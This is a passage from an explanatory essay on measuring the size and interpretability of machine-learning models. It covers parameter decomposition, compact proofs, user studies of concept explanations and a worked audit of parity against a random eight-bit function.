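If α is zero, the best solution is to keep the whole network as one component. Naming that component takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the explanation has zero length but doesn't explain anything about the network. As α rises, the method merges pieces only if they are nearly always active together, and when α is high enough, every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but training was sensitive to its settings.

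Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into rank-one pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each position in a text. On average 205 do, about 2% of those in use. The sizes in this table follow from the published dimensions:

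| Item | Size | In the count of 205? |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces that matter at one position | 205 | Yes |
| Numbers inside those pieces | 315,000 to 787,000 | No |
| All 9,972 pieces in use | 15 to 38 million numbers | No |
| Network that selects the pieces | About 540 million weights | No |

The full set of pieces is about as large as the 28 million weights outside the model's token table, so an explanation is smaller than the model only because each input needs few pieces. The network that selects the pieces is eight times the size of the model. A reader who doesn't understand this network can still check its choices by removing the unselected pieces and comparing the outputs, but needs the network to explain how the model handles new text.

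Running the model on only the selected pieces measures how much the short explanation leaves out. The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe how a decomposition could reproduce a network's outputs without reflecting how the network works. It could contain a separate component for each training input that produces the right output for that input. Each input would then need only one component, and the decomposition would be a lookup table. To prevent this, they require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded components is removed, wholly or in part, and they search for the combinations that change the output most. After 20 search steps, the difference from the original output, measured by KL divergence, is 0.83, but after 320 steps it is 40.2. The protection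 is therefore incomplete, although they argue that full protection would be too strict, since the search can exploit harmless noise.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. Rank is an imperfect guide to simplicity because some of their rank-one pieces appeared to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input matched a pattern or its opposite. They therefore added a penalty on pieces that are needed often, which encourages such pieces to split. There may be other failures they haven't found, and they know of no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

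### Pricing the parts and their connections

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a cost that covers what the parts mean as well as how many there are. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes (operations) joined by wires, and add up three quantities:

- the bits needed to describe the diagram
- the bits needed to describe what each box computes
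- the bits needed to relate those computations to ideas that people have.

An explanation must also meet two conditions. First, what it says about a box based on the box's position in the diagram must agree with what the box does. Second, it must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each box's computation within a chosen margin of error. Calling a box "a mathematical function" is true but fails the second condition. If the margin is narrow, the label "quote detector" also fails unless it comes with the neuron's values.

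Their worked example is a linear model that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. A weight costs 8 bits, and a box or wire costs 16:

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared first step | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Colour separated from animal | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 |

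In the shared version, a first box turns 32 of the inputs into four numbers. The animal box takes those four numbers, and the colour box takes them and the other 32 inputs. The last version cuts the wire from the first box to the colour box, which saves 16 bits for the wire and 64 bits for its eight weights. The cut is valid if the wire made no difference to the colour scores. A reader can then study colour and animal separately.

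The explanation can be shorter still. As in the linear concept models, the two linear steps can merge into a single box that goes from the 32 inputs to the two animal scores with 64 weights instead of 136. The diagram then has seven boxes and wires and 128 weights, for a total of 1,136 bits. If the four intermediate numbers had a meaning, such as "has fur", this shorter version would lose it.

The example measures only the diagram and the weights. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the amount of explanation needed to relate the parts to human ideas is subjective, and that a shorter diagram improves the whole explanation only if it saves more than it adds to that amount. They prove that this condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. But someone must already know which models those are, so the difficult judgement is still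 needed to choose the code. Gauderis and colleagues say that the simple code in their example doesn't have this property.

### The length of a proof

A proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy can also serve as an explanation whose length can be measured. The longest way to prove it is to run the network on every possible input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for inputs of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64. Someone who knows how the network works can cover many inputs with one argument and write a shorter proof.

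*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this idea with several kinds of proof on each of 151 transformers. It estimates how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof is right about the model's structure. Proofs that left more unexplained tended to be longer, a correlation the researchers call suggestive. The parts of the proofs that they could not shorten also seemed to correspond to the parts of the networks that they did not understand.

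However, shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes one line and requires no understanding of the network, so a proof's length is informative only alongside the accuracy the proof guarantees.

Proof length is harder to manipulate than a count of edges or features, because labeling a node a "quote detector" does not prove what it does, and the proof must account for every part of the network that could change the result. Proof length still depends on which mathematical facts can be assumed without proof, much as description length depends on the reference language.

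Ayonrinde and Jaburi later compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They judged the proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good. The main obstacle is scaling them to larger models, as the Alignment Research Center's difficulty with a 432-parameter model suggests.

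## Choosing a measure and testing it

A count of parameters, layers or steps can miss whole parts of a system, and a count of bits depends on what the reference language contains. Someone who sets or audits a budget therefore has to choose a measure for the case at hand and then test it. The work takes six steps, and the first two belong before anyone designs a model:

1. State the purpose. If there are several, such as explaining single decisions, approving the whole model and saving memory, set a separate limit for each.
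2. Fix the raw input and the reference language. These decide what comes free, so a designer who chooses them afterwards can make almost any model look small.
3. Complete the component ledger, and write "unknown" where nobody can give a size.
4. Run substitution tests. Swap engineered features for their ingredients, concept names for random words, precise numbers for rounded ones and stored rows for the rows of other cases, then see what happens to accuracy.
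5. Try to defeat the measure. Ask a colleague or a coding agent to meet the limit on a task that has no simple solution.
6. Report several numbers. Useful ones are the total bits with and without the free library, the longest chain of steps, how many facts a reader has to check in one case, and how well people can predict the model's answers.

### The case for free components, and the case against

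A ledger lists every fixed component but doesn't settle which ones should count towards the budget. Counting them all in bits would often give absurd results. A child can follow the rule "if it has wings and webbed feet, it is a water bird", yet a network that finds wings in photos may have 88 million weights, or about 1.4 billion bits. One short line of code can check whether a row of eight bits contains an odd number of ones, which few people can see at a glance. Measured in bits, "has wings" would be millions of times more complex than the odd-or-even rule, although people recognise wings far more easily.

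Sokol and Vogt mention a finding from psychology that supports leaving such concepts out. Working memory holds only about seven items, but with practice people come to treat a familiar combination of items as one. People who already know what wings are, or how to add, can use the concept in a rule without thinking about its parts.

The objection is that knowing a concept's name is different from knowing how its detector behaves. In one project, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the best-rated descriptions as predictions of when each neuron would be active. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases the descriptions predicted, and the descriptions predicted only half of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron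 labeled "days of the week" missed a Thursday and responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Newer methods use counterexamples to revise such descriptions, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including near misses.

Concept bottleneck models have the same problem. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared concept labels from three vision-language models with expert labels. On bird photos, the best model had a precision of 97% (how often its labels were right) and a recall of 90% (how many real instances it found). On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, the model they rated best had a precision of only 32% and a recall of 30%. A classifier trained with that model's scores detected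 red pills in the pictures almost as well as one trained on expert labels, so its accuracy was not evidence that the concepts were good. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) still describes concepts from vision-language models as sometimes much worse than those learned from human labels.

A name can be vague even when a person detects the thing it names. In one scoring system for the clock drawing test, doctors judge whether there are "slight errors in the placement of the hands". To automate it, Souillard-Mandar and colleagues had to decide how many degrees count as slight. Addition requires no such decision, because it has an exact definition and anyone can show that a sum is wrong.

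### What people can predict from features and models

User studies give some idea of how much familiar features and small models help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices using a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or did not. All versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

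People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients of a larger model were the worst, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. Limiting the number of features therefore improved simulatability here, but showing the larger model's coefficients reduced it.

The same people were not better at noticing mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when people were told that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the coefficients had distracted those who saw them. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence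 that the number of features affects people's ability to pick the more accurate model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people did only slightly better than chance at predicting the output of text classifiers, and explanations didn't help, even for linear models.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested named concepts directly. They showed 125 people photos of scenes and asked which concepts from a list were present. People then used a weighted list of concepts to work out which of four answers a model had given:

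| Concepts listed | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photo | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| None, only example photos | Not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Even with a list of just eight everyday concepts, people missed more than a quarter of the ones present in a photo. The lists were barely more helpful than example photos for predicting the model's output, and results varied widely from person to person. This weakens the argument that people already understand such concepts, at least for crowd workers who look at a photo for a few seconds.

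A reader may also leave a detector's mistakes uncorrected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people and models that used only six concepts. In one group of tasks, people had to spot fraudulent emails from fuzzy concepts such as "operational tone", and in the other they had to tell apart two species of sparrow from visible ones such as "striped chest". People who could edit the concepts changed 22% of the wrong ones in the emails and 33% in the birds, compared with 9% and 5% of the right ones. They were clearly responding to real errors, but they left most errors uncorrected, and about a third of these people never changed anything.

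The concepts still had some value. For the sparrows, accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the model's answer alone and 83% with concepts that people could edit. The last two figures were not significantly different. People who edited at least one concept reached 86%, which was significantly higher than with the answer alone, but they may have been the more motivated participants.

### Conditions for leaving a component out

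These results suggest that a familiar name is too weak a reason for leaving a component out of a budget meant for human readers. Four conditions together seem reasonable:

- The intended readers can check the component's output for a single case by other means, and a trial has shown that they catch most of its errors.
- People fixed the component before the task, and it serves several unrelated tasks unchanged.
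- A second implementation of the same concept, or a person's own answers, can take its place without much loss of accuracy.
- It passes on nothing beyond what its name covers, which for a yes-or-no concept means a yes or a no.

Addition meets all four conditions. The program that sorts pen strokes in the clock test comes close, because a clinician can see and correct its mistakes, but it serves only one kind of test. ExternalRiskEstimate, the credit score inside the FICO models, fails the first condition while its formula is secret. The concept scores from a vision-language model usually fail the last, because the decimals they pass on can identify the class. A "has wings" detector could qualify if it gave yes-or-no answers and people had checked them on several kinds of photo.

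The check on unrelated tasks matters because detectors with the same name can differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained detectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", on two photo collections, using the same network's features. The detectors generally did well on the collection they were trained on. But the average similarity between the two versions of a concept was only 0.078, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the network's features and 0 means unrelated. They also used each collection to label 123 neurons in one network, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. For example, one neuron was labeled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

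The ledger should still list a component that meets the conditions, along with its size, even though the total excludes it. These conditions apply only to budgets for understanding.

### An audit on eight bits

The budget is meant to help a person understand the model. With a small example, a person can do the whole audit by hand. The raw input is a row of eight bits, so there are 256 possible inputs, and a function assigns yes or no to each. Parity assigns yes if the number of ones is odd. The random function, used for comparison, is a fixed list of 256 coin-toss results, one for each input.

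The audit uses two prices in bits. The first covers only what is specific to the function and treats the machinery, such as a cosine or a loop, as free. The second is the length of a Python expression or short program, at 8 bits per character. The Python code may use the standard maths library and can read the input either as eight separate bits or as a number from 0 to 255. The table gives the figures for parity:

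| Route | Parameters | Layers | Steps in a row | Bits, machinery free | Bits as Python | Works for the random function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 511 | 8 | 8 | 1,532 | 20,408 | Yes, with about 1,100 bits |
| 256-entry table | 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 | 2,088 | Yes, at the same size |
| One 256-bit number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 256 | 568 | Yes, at the same size |
| One cosine neuron | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 120 | No |
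| Ready-made parity feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 | No |
| 8-step loop | 5 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 152 | No |

A decision tree for parity has to test all eight bits on every branch, because changing any one bit changes the parity. It therefore needs 255 tests and 2⁸ = 256 leaves, the leaf count given in *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022). Its parameters are the input bit that each test reads and the answer at each leaf. Encoding the tree takes 4 bits per test and 2 per leaf. In the tree for the random function, two neighbouring leaves have the same answer half the time and can be merged, so about 184 leaves remain. Parity is therefore more complex than the random function when measured by node count.

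The table stores the 256 answers separately. The number joins them into one string of binary digits, and the model shifts the string by x places and reads a digit. The number is shorter in Python because the table, written as text, uses a whole character for every answer. For parity, both are longer than necessary because the string has a pattern. Starting from 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of the string with every digit flipped gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and reaches 256 digits after eight rounds.

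**The cosine neuron.** *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) proves that a single cosine unit computes parity for any number of bits. If s is the number of ones in the input, cos(πs) is 1 when s is even and −1 when it is odd. For eight bits, the proof in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) uses eight ordinary ReLU units, or 81 parameters counting every weight separately.

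A limit on precision would not exclude this neuron. Replacing π with 3, which takes two bits, still gives the right sign for every s from 0 to 8. The complexity is in the cosine, which goes up and down as often as the answer changes. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gets the same result with a zigzag function. For eight bits, the zigzag passes through nine points, so it is in effect a table with one answer for each possible number of ones. A reader can check either curve on a plot, so the neuron is a fair way to write parity if the curve also counts toward the budget.

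*Parity Decision Trees of Depth $O(4^d \log\|\widehat f\|_1)$ for Boolean Functions* (2026) studies trees whose nodes can test whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. One such test replaces all 255 tests in the ordinary tree. The only remaining parameter specifies which result means yes.

The loop keeps one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the loop reads a 1. Four bits specify the memory's next value for each combination of current value and input, and a fifth specifies its starting value.

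The last three routes fail for the random function. With one bit of memory and the same rule at every step, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible loops, which can produce at most 32 functions. The output of the cosine neuron with one shared weight depends only on the number of ones in the input. Even if each bit has its own weight, at unlimited precision, the neuron can produce at most about 10²⁵ of the 10⁷⁷ possible functions. Counting the distinct cases gives this limit, since the inputs are 0 or 1 and adding a full period of the cosine to a weight therefore changes nothing.

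The parity feature fails because it is unrelated to the coin tosses. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) uses the fact that a tree can recover a function from its product with parity by adding one parity test. This helps if the product is simpler than the function. But multiplying a random function by parity flips some of its outputs and gives another random function, so the extra test doesn't help.

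A designer could instead supply a ready-made feature that returns the random function's answers. Its row in the table would match the parity feature's except in the Python column, with one parameter, one layer, one step and one bit. Only the parity feature meets the conditions for free components. Anyone can check parity by counting, and engineers use it for many purposes, such as catching errors in stored data. Checking the other feature requires the list of 256 coin tosses, and no other task needs that feature.

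For parity, an auditor could report 64 bits in Python, 1 bit for readers who accept parity as a known concept, and eight steps to work out an answer by hand. The tree's 1,532 bits are also worth reporting, as the figure for someone who can use only tests of single bits.

### Why a random function can't be small

The audit treats the random function as complex, but it tried only six routes, and a cleverer one might exist. A counting argument makes that extremely unlikely. There are 2²⁵⁶ functions of eight bits, so a plain list of answers takes 256 bits. To shorten a function by k bits, someone needs a description of at most 256 − k bits. Fewer than 2^(257 − k) such descriptions exist, and each describes at most one function. The share of functions that can be shortened by k bits is therefore less than

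2^(257 − k) / 2^256 = 2^(1 − k)

The share of functions that can be shortened by k bits is at most about 2^(−k), within a factor of two. Fewer than one function in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits. To reach parity's 64 bits, a function would have to be shortened by 192 bits, and fewer than one in 10⁵⁷ can be.

The argument holds for any reference language, provided that people fixed it before tossing the coins. (Afterwards, a designer can add a symbol that means exactly this function.)

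This gives a test for any proposed measure. If a freshly drawn random function can be built into a model that the measure rates as small, the measure fails, because the model must contain the function's information and the measure hasn't counted it. The parameter count fails, since one 256-bit parameter can encode any function. The layer count and the step count fail because the table needs few of either. The node count and the total number of bits pass.

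The same test works on real data. A tester labels 1,000 actual inputs yes or no by coin toss and asks someone to fit the labels within the budget. The labels contain 1,000 bits of information, while ten 32-bit parameters hold only 320. If a model within that limit reproduces every label, most of the information must be outside the counted part, for instance in the program code or in a table. If nobody succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the budget counts everything, because the result depends on how hard they tried.

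The random-function test can't detect complexity that was already in place before the coin tosses. The parity feature contains the entire solution for parity but doesn't help with the random function. Similarly, a frozen bird encoder does most of the computation needed to recognise birds but would probably help little with random labels. The auditor needs substitution tests to measure what such components contribute. Another limit of the random-function test is that the node count passes it despite rating parity as more complex than a random function.

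### Short rules that are hard to follow

A small number of bits limits how much a designer can have hidden, but the model may still be hard to understand. Two Python expressions show the difference. In both, x is the input as a number and b is the list of its bits:

- `sum(b)%2` is parity.
- `x*x>>8&1` squares the number and returns the ninth binary digit from the right.

Each has eight characters, so each takes 64 bits. Someone who reads the first knows that changing any bit of the input reverses the answer, and can find the answer for a new input by counting. For the inputs from 100 to 107, the second gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A mathematician could find some regularities in it, but most readers would have to square the number and convert the result to binary for each input.

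Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured this kind of difference in a survey with 334 responses. People predicted the outputs of formulas and answered questions about how they behave, such as whether they can be negative. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into a score, and fitted a rule that predicts it as a percentage:

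79.1 − 0.2 · size − 0.5 · operations − 3.4 · non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 · nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. The rule gives a sum of eight variables, which has a size of 15, a score of about 73. It gives sin(cos(x)), which has a size of only 3, a score of about 66. The rule explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and the people who answered were mostly comfortable with mathematics. Even so, it suggests that which operations a formula uses can matter more than how many symbols it has.

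A budget for understanding therefore needs a trial with its intended readers as well as a limit on bits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a suitable design, in which people predict a model's answers before and after they see an explanation. Without the first round, a tester can't tell whether people learned an answer from the explanation or would have guessed it anyway. The trial could also measure time and accuracy, which *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) set out to compare with the number of operations as people worked through logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks by hand. For the two eight-character rules, a tester could give people 20 new inputs, time them, and then ask which single bits would change the answer. The last question is the most informative, because people can get all 20 answers right by following the instructions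 without learning anything general about the rule.
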